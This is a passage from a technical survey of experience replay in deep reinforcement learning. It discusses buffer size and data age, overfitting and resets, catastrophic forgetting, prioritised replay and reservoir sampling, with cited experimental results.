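Lazic and colleagues let the policy change in their 2021 analysis, but studied a regularised form of policy iteration that limits how far the policy moves each time. They bounded the reward lost during learning. Fan and colleagues analysed DQN itself with a finite number of samples in 2020, but replaced the buffer with independent draws from a fixed distribution. According to Di Castro Shashua and colleagues, this essentially turns DQN into fitted Q-iteration, an older method that repeatedly fits the network to targets computed for a whole data set.

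## Buffer size, old data and overfitting to stored experience

A batch of 32 transitions drawn from a buffer of a million is almost as good as 32 independent samples, but the buffer can hold data from a policy the agent stopped using hours ago. The agent also trains on each stored transition many times, so the network may come to fit the buffer better than it fits new experience. The designer has to choose how much data to keep and how many updates to make per step.

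### Bias and variance in replayed policy gradients

Old data cause the clearest problem for policy gradients, which are averages over the states and actions of the current policy. Zheng and colleagues analyse an agent that collects a block of $n$ transitions at each iteration and keeps the blocks from its last $B$ policies. To use a block from policy $i$ at iteration $k$, the agent multiplies each transition's gradient by the likelihood ratio

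$$\frac{\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(a\mid s)}.$$

An action that the current policy takes twice as often as the old one therefore counts double. The ratio corrects for how often the policy chooses each action in a state, but not for how often the agent reaches that state. If the old policy spent 30 seconds in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the current one spends five seconds there, the old block still has too many screens from that room.

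Averaging over more blocks reduces noise. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average absolute correlation between the gradient estimates of any two blocks, counting each block's correlation of 1 with itself. If no single block's estimate has more than $c$ times the variance of a fresh one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{replayed gradient}) \le c\,\bar\rho\;\mathrm{Var}(\text{fresh gradient}).$$

With ten blocks and a correlation of 0.3 between different blocks, $\bar\rho$ is 0.37. At $c = 1.05$, the variance is at most 39% of the variance from the fresh block alone. A thousand blocks would lower this bound only to 32%.

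The bias, meanwhile, can keep growing. With $U_k$ for the set of reused blocks and $\eta_\ell$ for the step size at iteration $\ell$, the bias is at most

$$\frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{i\in U_k}\left[Z_1\,t\sum_{\ell=i-t}^{i}\eta_\ell \;+\; Z_2\sum_{\ell=i-t}^{k}\eta_\ell\right] + 2M\varphi(nt).$$

$Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $M$ are constants, and $t$ can be any time lag smaller than $i$. The function $\varphi(nt)$ bounds how much the state still depends on where the agent was $nt$ steps earlier, so it is small when the environment mixes quickly. The sum up to $k$ bounds how far the policy has moved since the agent collected the block. With a constant step size and a lag of 5, the sum is 7 times the step size for a block one iteration old and 106 times the step size for a block 100 iterations old.

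An earlier paper, *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021), presents such bounds as the first formal support for the practitioners' rule against replaying data that are too old. These are upper bounds, so the actual bias may be much smaller. In the convergence theorem of the 2026 paper, a larger buffer only increases the bound, and the lower variance does not improve the rate. The theory therefore explains how old data may harm learning, but it does not prove that replay speeds up learning.

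Their selection rule reuses a block only if its reweighted gradient has at most $c$ times the variance of a fresh one. Checking this directly for every stored block is slow, so in practice the agent compares the policies instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_k}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_i}\right)\right] \le \log\left(1 + (c-1)\,\frac{\zeta}{\zeta+1}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and $\zeta$ is the variance of the fresh gradient divided by its squared average. Noisier gradients raise the limit, so the agent can reuse older data. For example, with a very noisy gradient, $c = 1.05$, and two actions that the current policy takes equally often, the agent can reuse a block if the old policy took each action between about 35% and 65% of the time. The rule is designed only to control variance, because bias is hard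 to estimate, but limiting the distance between policies also excludes much of the data that would cause the most bias.

Zheng and colleagues added the rule to three policy-gradient methods, PPO, TRPO and A2C, and tested them on four small control tasks with five seeds each. Average final reward rose in all twelve comparisons, for example from 328 to 468 for PPO on pole balancing and from 159 to 737 for A2C on a related pendulum task. The best buffer size depended on the method. PPO learned noticeably more slowly when the buffer held 1,000 or 1,500 past policies, A2C did best with buffers of those sizes, and TRPO performed about the same at every size.

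### Why both small and large buffers can slow learning

A buffer can be too large even when off-policy learning handles old data correctly. Liu and Zou (2017) show this in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, using a game simple enough to solve with equations. An agent starts at position −5 and moves along a line in steps of 0.01, and its reward is a linear function of its position. It estimates this function with two weights, a slope and an intercept, so it can represent the function exactly. Liu and Zou replaced the sequence of replay updates with a differential equation and measured the total error in the two weights after 1,000 steps.

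With batches of 10, the best buffer held about 250 transitions. Smaller buffers did worse because of what Liu and Zou call overshooting, in which an update moves some weights in the wrong direction. At the start, the slope is 0.1 too low and the intercept 0.5 too high. Training only on data from position −5 would remove the prediction error there but leave the slope 0.09 too high and the intercept 0.46 too high. The agent needs data from other positions to separate the two errors.

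Larger buffers did worse because they slowed the correction of the slope. If the intercept is right, the slope error shrinks at a rate proportional to the average squared position in the buffer. An agent that has moved steadily to the right reaches position 5 at step 1,000. The average squared position is then about 24.5 in a buffer of the last 10 transitions, but 6.25 in a buffer of the last 750, which includes many positions near zero. The best size therefore depends on the task. With batches of 40, larger buffers were always better.

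Liu and Zou also propose an agent that adjusts its buffer size during training by checking the TD errors of its oldest transitions.

Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, tested buffers of 100 to a million transitions on a maze-like grid, the Lunar Lander task and *Pong*, with batches of 10. When the agent stored its values for the grid in a table, the buffer of 100 gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. With a neural network on the same grid, agents with no buffer or a buffer of 100 learned nothing. An agent with a buffer of 10,000 learned quickly, while agents with buffers of 100,000 and a million never found the best route. A table has no shared weights for recent experience to overwrite, so the comparison suggests that the network needed the larger buffer mainly to avoid overfitting to recent experience.

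Zhang and Sutton attribute the harm from large buffers to delay. If the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of $m$ transitions, the chance that it has drawn a new one within $k$ steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{k}.$$

If the agent samples one transition uniformly per step from a full buffer, the chance that it has replayed a new transition within 100 steps is 63% for a buffer of 100 but only 0.1% for a buffer of 100,000. On average, it uses each transition equally often in both cases, but much later with the large buffer. If the transition contains a rare success, the agent keeps collecting data until then with a policy that has not learned from it.

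Zhang and Sutton's remedy, combined experience replay, puts the newest transition into every batch with nine random ones. It adds almost no computation, and it made agents on the grid and Lunar Lander much less sensitive to buffer size, but it did little for *Pong*. They call the method only a workaround and consider replay itself badly flawed.

The harm from large buffers did not carry over to standard Atari agents.

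### Separating buffer size from data age

Enlarging a buffer normally adds data and makes the oldest data older at the same time. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied the two separately. They define the age of a transition as the number of gradient updates the agent has made since collecting it. The age of the oldest data is then

$$\text{age} = \text{buffer capacity} \times \text{replay ratio},$$

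where the replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. The 2015 version of DQN has a capacity of a million and a replay ratio of 0.25, so its oldest data are 250,000 updates old. Changing the replay ratio along with the capacity allows any combination of size and age.

The team trained Rainbow on 14 Atari games with three seeds each. The table gives the median percentage change in score compared with the standard settings, a capacity of a million and an age of 250,000:

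| Buffer capacity | Oldest data 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9 | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,000 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | 0 | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.2 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | −54.6 |

Larger buffers generally did better at the same age, and fresher data generally did better at the same capacity. Every agent made the same number of updates, so those with lower replay ratios played for longer, which complicates the comparison. The agent with a buffer of 10 million transitions and an age of 250,000 collected ten times as many frames as the standard one.

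Comparing agents with equal replay ratios removes this difference. At a ratio of 0.25, the change in score was −31.9% with a capacity of 100,000 transitions, 0 with a million and +28.7% with 10 million, even though the oldest data became ten times older with each increase. At a ratio of 0.025, the change was +16.9% with a million transitions and +18.3% with 10 million. For Rainbow, a larger buffer improved scores substantially at the usual ratio, but made little difference when the agent collected ten times as much new experience per update.

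Fresher data were sometimes worse. At a capacity of 10 million, reducing the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 lowered the median gain because of two games with rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Agents that trained only on data from their newest policies seemed unable to find these rewards.

### Why Rainbow gains from a larger buffer and DQN does not

For DQN, a buffer ten times larger changed the score by +0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and −0.4% at a fixed age. Rainbow in this implementation is DQN with four additions: prioritised sampling, the Adam optimiser, predictions of the whole distribution of returns, and $n$-step targets. Fedus and colleagues added each of the four to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, on 20 games. Only the $n$-step targets mattered for whether a larger buffer helped. These use $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping:

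$$\gamma^n \max_b Q(s_{t+n}, b) \;+\; \sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^j\, r_{t+j}.$$

The result is surprising because $n$-step targets are less suited to old data. Unlike one-step targets, they include rewards that depend on the old policy's later actions.

The researchers tested two explanations for why a larger buffer helps with $n$-step targets. The first was that the factor $\gamma^n$ makes training more stable by reducing the influence of the agent's own estimates. But one-step targets with the discount reduced to $\gamma^n$ gave no benefit from a larger buffer. The second was that $n$-step targets are noisier because they add up more chance events, and a larger buffer reduces the effect of this noise by holding more varied data. If so, the gain should shrink in less random games. The Atari simulator can randomly repeat the agent's previous action, and switching this off reduced the gain, especially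 for larger $n$, but did not remove it. Noise therefore explains only part of the effect. This is some evidence that replay helps by averaging out noisy updates, in addition to its effect on correlation.

### Endpoint Replay

Neighbouring transitions are so similar that storing every one from a long stretch of play may be unnecessary. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that covers a similar stretch with far fewer transitions.

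Keeping only every tenth transition does not work. Each stored transition has a target that depends on the value of its next state, but the transition that starts from that state is no longer in the buffer. The agent never corrects this value directly, so the value drifts as updates for other states change the shared weights. The researchers call such targets unanchored. They took 1,000 transitions from a trained agent in Pinball, a game about steering a ball around obstacles, and reduced them to about 100. A network that continued training on isolated transitions diverged.

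Endpoint Replay keeps a small buffer of the newest transitions. As transitions leave the buffer, it joins each run of $n$ into one longer jump from $s_t$ to $s_{t+n}$, whose reward is the discounted sum of the rewards in between. The next jump starts at $s_{t+n}$, so the agent also trains on every state it uses as a target. In the Pinball test, the roughly 100 linked jumps led to correct values.

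The jumps still include rewards from older, usually worse policies, which makes their targets too low. To compensate, the method gives weight $\tau$ to errors that would raise the estimate and $1-\tau$ to errors that would lower it, so a $\tau$ above 0.5 pushes estimates above the average outcome. The proof that this reaches the best policy holds only for deterministic environments. In a random environment, a high estimate might reflect luck instead of a better choice.

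Endpoint Replay matched a standard large buffer in Pinball and on 12 Atari games with 10 to 50 times less storage, or 20,000 to 100,000 items compared with a standard buffer of a million. It also beat ordinary buffers of the same reduced size, whether they used one-step or 10-step targets. The agent apparently needs the long history but not every step of it. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where 20 widely spaced samples were almost as informative as 2,048 consecutive ones. With bootstrapping, the stored pieces must also connect.

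### Detecting overfitting to the buffer

An agent can check for overfitting to the buffer without collecting fresh data. It holds some transitions out of training and compares the TD error on them, called the validation TD error, with the TD error on the transitions it trains on.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) used an early version of this test. It retraced a training run and refitted the network at each stage with different amounts of data, then measured the exact error over the states and actions of the current policy. More samples reduced this error, so overfitting occurred. Data from a replay buffer gave the lowest error, even though they came from older policies. The paper concludes that replay works mainly by reducing overfitting and covering more of the state space. This is evidence that wider coverage is a main benefit of replay, in addition to decorrelation,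 the usual explanation.

The risk of overfitting grows with the replay ratio, and if the buffer never discards anything, most of that risk comes from the earliest data. An agent that makes $R$ updates per step with batches of $K$ draws the transition from step $i$ about $KR\ln(T/i)$ times by step $T$. With batches of 256, one update per step and a million steps, it draws the transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times and the one from step 500,000 about 177 times. At 32 updates per step, the count for step 1,000 rises to about 57,000.

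### The primacy bias and resets

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that deep RL agents overfit to their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. In their most extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them before training normally. It had not recovered after almost a million further transitions.

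In a second test, a SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. To find out whether bad data or bad learning was the cause, the researchers gave its buffer to a newly initialised agent. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them.

Their remedy is to reset the network. At regular intervals, the agent replaces the weights in some or all layers with new random ones but keeps the buffer. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well did great harm. The researchers averaged scores over the middle half of runs, using the best replay ratio and target length for each method:

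| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games, little data | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, from joint states | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most at high replay ratios. With 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score.

These experiments show that resets work, but not which problem they fix. A reset removes overfitting, but it also removes wildly wrong value estimates and restores plasticity. If a fresh network can learn from the same data that an old one cannot, that is close to the formal definition of loss of plasticity.

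### Overfitting or runaway value estimates

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, tried to rule out other causes in a task where a simulated fish has to swim to a target and SAC gets much worse as the replay ratio rises. They recorded a successful agent's experience and fed it to new agents in the original order. High replay ratios still did harm, so poor data collection could not be the whole cause. The harm remained when they shuffled the recording first, so the temporal order of the data was not the reason either.

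They then asked which measurement best predicts the right replay ratio. For each measurement, they chose the ratio with the best value among 1, 3, 9 and 20, and checked how well the chosen agent performed. A rank of 1 is the best and 4 the worst, so random choice would average 2.5:

| Measurement | Rank on the fish task | Rank over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation of the policy's actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
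| Error against actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation TD error was clearly the best guide on the fish task. Over all seven tasks, it led the next best by only about 0.09, a little under twice the standard errors of about 0.05, so the evidence that overfitting is the main cause everywhere is weaker. Li and colleagues also say that overfitting may occur alongside other causes or result from them.

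They used validation TD error to choose between forms of regularisation (restrictions that discourage overfitting). Their method trains several agents on one shared buffer, each with a different form, and lets the agent with the lowest error act. It often matched or beat the best single form of regularisation.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, argue that overfitting alone does not explain the primacy bias. They repeated the extreme test on a simpler task, with 1,000 transitions and up to 100,000 updates. The value estimates grew far too large even for the stored transitions, whereas a network that was only overfitting would have estimated those values accurately. The agents could still learn afterwards, but it took a long time.

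The growth in values probably starts with the targets, which use the value of the action the current policy would take in the next state. If the buffer has no example of that action, its estimated value can be far too high. The large error then causes a large update, and the Adam optimiser's running averages of past gradients spread the effect further. The researchers tested this by forcing the policy to stay close to actions in the buffer during the extreme phase. Values still grew, but much less.

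A one-line change prevented the growth. It divides the network's final features by their length, so only the last layer can set the scale of the values. Across 15 tasks, an agent with this change and eight updates per step scored about as well on average as an ordinary agent with resets and 32 updates. At 32 updates, adding resets to the changed agent gave the best average results. Runaway values are therefore a major cause but not the only one.

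Li and colleagues already normalised the last layer's features in their experiments, and high replay ratios still harmed performance on the fish task, so runaway values are unlikely to explain their result. The two studies probably describe different failures that both become more common as the replay ratio rises.

Other studies also suggest that overestimation plays a role. In *Topological Experience Replay* (2022), raising the replay ratio from 0.25 to 2 did not consistently improve the baseline agents, and their average value estimates rose far above the highest possible return. *MAD-TD* (2024) traces the problem to actions that the current policy prefers but the buffer does not contain. Its agents learn a model of the environment and train on some of the model's predictions for those actions, which keeps training stable at high replay ratios.

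### Replay ratios and resets in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have made resets less necessary. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SimbaV2, a network that keeps its features and weights at a fixed length. Without resets, its predecessor, Simba, stopped improving at two updates per step on a set of hard control tasks and at one on a set of humanoid robot tasks. SimbaV2 kept improving as the number of updates per step rose, and resets made it slightly worse because the agent lost time recovering. A version with the other changes but without the normalisation did not scale.

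*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes resets as drastic and computationally wasteful, because the agent must repeatedly relearn from scratch. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that the paper's combination of batch and weight normalisation works reliably without resets at up to five updates per step.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) finds that larger networks generally have lower TD errors on both training and held-out data, contrary to the textbook view that larger models overfit more. The paper attributes this to moving targets. After an update reduces the error on a batch, the target network follows, which also shifts the targets for unseen transitions and can raise their errors. A larger network can keep its predictions for different transitions more separate. On this explanation,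 overfitting to the buffer is partly a form of interference, and the remedies are smaller batches or a larger network.

Panahi and colleagues report that widely used implementations still follow DQN, sampling uniformly from the last million transitions with a low replay ratio. *WarpSAC* (2026) studies how many of the older stabilising techniques off-policy agents still need when massively parallel simulation fills the buffer with more varied data.

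## Forgetting that remains with replay, and choosing what to store and replay

Random draws from a buffer of a million transitions make successive batches almost independent, but agents with buffers of that size still lose skills they learned earlier in the same game. The best-known evidence comes from an Atari study by Fedus and colleagues, who split games into segments by score. They measured errors and also trained a separate network on each of two parts of a game, which removes interference between the parts.

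### The Memento experiment

A Rainbow agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with an extra internal reward to encourage exploration, quickly reached a score of 6,600 and then stayed there despite further training. A second agent, called the Memento agent, began with a copy of the first agent's network. It started every episode where the first had stalled and trained only on what happened after that point. It reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum score of 14,500.

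The two agents share no weights, so what the copy learns about the later rooms cannot change the original's estimates for the earlier ones. The original had already found the later rooms, since its buffer contained transitions from beyond the plateau, but it could not learn their values without getting worse at the earlier rooms. An agent with random weights, started from the same position, also got past the plateau.

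To repeat the test on other games, the researchers needed an automatic way to find a starting point. They sampled a trajectory from the trained agent's buffer and took the earliest moment at which the score was highest. The median changes in score across the Atari games were:

| Change | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow agent, one starting point | +25.0% |
| Second Rainbow agent, several starting points | +11.9% |
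| Second DQN agent, one starting point | +17.0% |
| One Rainbow agent, trained for 400 million frames instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| One Rainbow agent, network twice as large | +7.4% or none |

The paper reports a 7.4% gain from the larger network in the main text but no median improvement in the appendix. Both results are far below the 25% gain from a second agent. About three quarters of the games improved for both Rainbow and DQN.

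### Other explanations for the gain

The second agent has a separate network, but it also has an easier start, since it begins every episode at the best point of a recorded trajectory. The original agent reaches that point only in some episodes and spends most of its frames getting there, so the second agent also collects far more data from the later part of the game. Doubling the original's training time does not rule out the effect of this extra data, because the original spends most of the additional frames on the early part too.

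The paper doesn't include a stricter test, in which a single network would begin half its episodes from the same starting points and half from the normal start. If that network also got past the plateau, a shortage of data from late in the game would explain the result better than interference would.

The choice of starting point also affects the size of the gain. Starting only from a position that no agent can escape hides any benefit. With several starting points, performance improved in more games, but the median gain fell by about half, possibly because the agent had to learn to play from more varied situations.

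The original agent's weights made little difference. A second Rainbow agent did somewhat better with those weights than with random ones, while a second DQN agent did somewhat worse. What the network learned about the early game was apparently of limited use later.

### Errors across game segments

Measuring TD error avoids the problem of the easier start. The researchers took a trained agent, continued training it on transitions from only one segment with the target network fixed, and recorded how much the TD error changed in every segment. Fixed targets make the task ordinary supervised learning, so moving targets cannot cause these changes. The results form a matrix with one row for each training segment and one column for each segment tested.

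In *Pong*, training on almost any segment lowered the errors in all of them. *Q\*bert* was similar, except that errors in the opening segment consistently rose. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on one segment raised the errors in all the others. In *Breakout*, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse.

The second agent had made clear progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Breakout* but little in *Pong* and *Q\*bert*, as the interference explanation predicts. But four games are a small sample, and a higher TD error does not always mean a lower score.

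### Swings in the buffer's contents

Fedus and colleagues also tracked how much of the experience the agent drew from its buffer came from each of five segments of *Montezuma's Revenge*. At first the agent trained only on the opening segment, because it had not found the others. Later it trained on all five, and then almost entirely on the last. After it had discovered all of them, the mix kept shifting between segments.

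A uniform buffer can also become unbalanced, because it stores experience in proportion to the time the agent spends in each place. Suppose an agent crosses the first room in 5 seconds and spends the other 295 seconds of each episode elsewhere, mostly in a room it cannot leave. The first room then makes up 1.7% of the buffer, and 58% of batches of 32 contain no transition from it. Each batch is still a random sample of the buffer, so decorrelation works as intended, but the buffer contains very little from the first room, even though a mistake there ends the episode before the agent reaches anything else.

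### Prioritised replay

An agent can change the mix without changing what it stores by drawing some transitions more often than others. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favour transitions with large TD errors, on the grounds that the agent has most to learn from them. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

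where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives every transition some chance. At $\alpha = 0$ the draws are uniform, and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates them on large errors. A second version sets $p_i$ to one divided by the transition's rank when the buffer is sorted by error, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

Drawing unevenly changes the average update, and so the values the network settles on. To correct this, the agent multiplies each TD error by an importance weight,

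$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

and then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they only ever shrink updates. The correction is complete at $\beta = 1$. The researchers started it at 0.4 in the version based on error size and raised it to 1 by the end of training, arguing that a small bias matters little while the policy and targets are still changing.

In a buffer with 99 transitions whose error is 0.1 and one whose error is 1, setting $\alpha = 0.6$ makes the agent draw the high-error transition 3.9% of the time instead of 1%, about four times as often as any other. Setting $\beta = 0.4$ shrinks that transition's updates to 58% of their uncorrected size, relative to the rest, so it still has about 2.3 times the influence it would have under uniform replay. At $\beta = 1$ the extra influence disappears on average, but the agent makes about four small updates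 where uniform replay would make one large one. The researchers regard these smaller updates as a benefit, since a gradient is only accurate for small steps.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* uses a chain of states as its motivating example. Each state has two actions, one of which ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only if it chooses the correct action in every state. With ten states, random play succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes, so the one useful transition is stored among a great many from failed episodes. Prioritised replay learned the values in far fewer updates than uniform replay, and its advantage grew with the size of the buffer.

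On Atari, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% of the gap between random and human play. For Double DQN, a variant that overestimates values less, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with priorities based on error size and to 113% with priorities based on error rank. Agents using prioritised replay matched the final performance of those using uniform replay in about 40% to 47% of the training time. These agents are long out of date, but the method became a standard part of Rainbow and its successors. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language and vision-language models and accounts for how fresh the stored data is.

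Prioritised replay can make the swings between segments worse. New transitions enter the buffer with the highest priority, which favours whichever part of the game the agent is exploring. The agent also updates a transition's stored error only when it draws it. DQN makes eight draws per step from a million transitions, so even under uniform replay a transition waits 125,000 steps between draws on average, and one with a small stored error waits longer under prioritised replay. If training on the last room ruins the estimates for the first, the first room's stored errors remain small for a long time. Once the agent draws those transitions, their priorities jump and it replays the first room more often again.

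However, prioritisation is probably not the main cause of the forgetting. DQN samples uniformly from its replay buffer, and a second DQN agent still improved the median score by 17%.

### Choosing what to keep

Prioritised replay cannot recover data that a standard first-in, first-out buffer has discarded. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. SAC, with a buffer of a million transitions, kept its skill at earlier tasks as long as enough of their data remained in the buffer. PPO, which has no replay buffer, and a world-model agent called Drama forgot earlier tasks after the task switches. At one stored transition per step, SAC's buffer starts to lose the first task's data at step 1,000,000 and holds none of it after step 1,500,000.

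Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared four rules for deciding what to keep. Their agents had a small first-in, first-out buffer for recent data and a separate long-term memory. The long-term memory ranked its contents by one of the following rules and discarded the lowest-ranked first:

- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest TD errors.
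- **Reward** keeps those followed by the largest returns, positive or negative.
- **Distribution matching** keeps a uniform random sample of everything the agent has ever experienced.
- **Coverage** spreads the sample over the state space by discarding transitions that have the most neighbours within a fixed distance.

Distribution matching seems to require the whole history, but a method called reservoir sampling does it with a fixed amount of storage. Suppose the memory has $n$ places. The agent stores the $t$-th transition with probability $n/t$, in place of a randomly chosen old one. By induction, each earlier transition was in the memory with probability $n/(t-1)$ before this step. It survives the step with probability

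$$1 - \frac{n}{t}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{t-1}{t},$$

so it is still there with probability $n/t$, the same as the newest. Isele and Cosgun get the same result by giving each transition a random number and keeping those with the highest numbers. After 50 million steps, a reservoir of a million transitions holds one in fifty from every period, while an ordinary buffer of the same size holds only the last 2% of the history.

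In the main test, a simulated car learned to get through five kinds of road junction, with 10,000 transitions on each. An agent with an unlimited buffer retained all five skills and beat networks trained on single tasks, but an agent with only a first-in, first-out buffer of 1,000 transitions forgot. Choosing what to store by distribution matching or coverage performed nearly as well as the unlimited buffer, whereas choosing by surprise or reward did not prevent forgetting.

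Surprise makes prioritised replay effective, but it fails here as a rule for what to store. A large TD error marks something the network has not learned, whereas a memory meant to preserve skills needs examples of what it has learned. Schaul and colleagues had already noted that erasing a transition is more final than drawing it less often, so a storage rule may need more emphasis on diversity.

Distribution matching was also best on a grid world with four rooms and on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks. The driving results come from only three trials per setting, but the comparison separates the effects of coverage and decorrelation, which are mixed together when DQN loses its whole buffer. Every agent drew at random from its stored data, and only the choice of what to store differed, so the gain came from broader coverage of past experience rather than decorrelation.

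A buffer that matches the history holds little data from a task that was trained only briefly. In another test, the car trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on crossing a six-lane road for 25,000. Right turns make up 7.4% of that history, so a reservoir of 1,000 steps would hold about 74 from right turns. Selecting for coverage kept more right-turn data and more of the skill. But coverage needs a sensible measure of distance between states, and it did poorly on the digit tasks, probably because the distance measure was poor.

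### Mixing new and replayed data

A method with a long-term memory still needs a rule for how much of each batch to draw from it. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) presents CLEAR, which uses equal amounts of new and replayed experience. Because CLEAR is an actor-critic method, it corrects for old data with the likelihood ratio between the current and old policies. The ratio is capped so that rare actions cannot produce very large updates.

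On replayed data it also penalises the network for drifting away from its past outputs. With $\mu$ for the policy that collected the data, $\pi$ for the current one and $V_{\text{old}}$ for the value estimate stored at the time, the two cloning losses are

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \left(V(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)\right)^2 .$$

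The policy loss becomes very large if the current policy almost never chooses an action that the old one often took. The two losses have small weights, 0.01 and 0.005, compared with 1 for the policy-gradient loss.

The researchers trained one network on three navigation tasks in a repeating sequence. The table gives the average reward over the whole of training, so it also counts the dips after each switch:

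| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In sequence with CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

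One network could learn all three tasks at once about as well as three networks learned them separately, so the tasks are compatible and the loss in the third row comes from learning them in sequence. Replay without cloning achieves about 80% to 93% of CLEAR's gain. CLEAR also replays unbroken stretches of experience instead of shuffled single steps, so most of its benefit must come from continuing to train on old tasks.

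Training only on replayed data made agents learn new tasks more slowly. The researchers inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence, and an agent trained only on replay did worse on it the later it appeared, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer. With a half-and-half mix of new and replayed data, the timing made no difference.

The buffer normally held half of all the frames in a run. In a run of 900 million frames, a reservoir of only 5 million frames did nearly as well, with slightly more forgetting. The researchers suggest that the extra forgetting may have come from the network overfitting to the few examples in the buffer.

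The main alternatives to CLEAR protect weights instead of storing data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Progress & Compress uses EWC to merge each newly learned task into a single network. Unlike CLEAR, both require information about when the task changes. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR trained on 75% new and 25% replayed data did significantly better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress. EWC's result is partly due to the measure used, average reward over training. An unprotected network can score well on this measure because it relearns old games quickly when they return, and it beat EWC on some games.

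In 2026 Shen and colleagues found that a similar mix helps language models. They repeated their supervised experiment with the answers in their original order and added an equal-sized batch of earlier answers to each update. This consistently reduced forgetting, with benefits similar to shuffling the data. But replay also reuses some answers, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from reuse and how much from a steadier mix.

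### Replay without stored data

When storing past data is impractical, a network can generate substitutes. In pseudorehearsal, which Robins proposed in 1995, the program feeds random inputs to the network before new training begins and records the outputs. It then mixes these pairs with the new data so that the network keeps producing the same outputs for those inputs. The random inputs look nothing like real states, but they activate the deeper layers in roughly the patterns the network learned.

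Marochko, Johard and Mazzara (2017), in *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents*, planned a test on balancing two poles but reported no results. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, note that the brain seems to replay processed versions of experience instead of exact recordings, and that some artificial networks now store internal features instead of raw images. Later methods train a separate model to generate realistic past data, and some RL agents already have such a model.

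### Replay in learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the current situation and action. Agents in the Dreamer family train a world model on sequences from a replay buffer, then train their policy on trajectories the model generates. The policy can therefore keep training on an old task without the agent returning to it, as long as the model still predicts that task well.

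Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with DreamerV2 on three small maze tasks, one after another. With 750,000 steps per task, DreamerV2 reached an average performance of 0.72, compared with 0.03 for CLEAR. With ten times as many steps, CLEAR reached only 0.64. DreamerV2's buffer held 2 million of the run's 2.25 million steps, so it had discarded little by the end.

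Four harder tasks of a million steps each, with a buffer of a million, caused more forgetting. Reservoir sampling reduced it most reliably. Results for the other rules were mixed:

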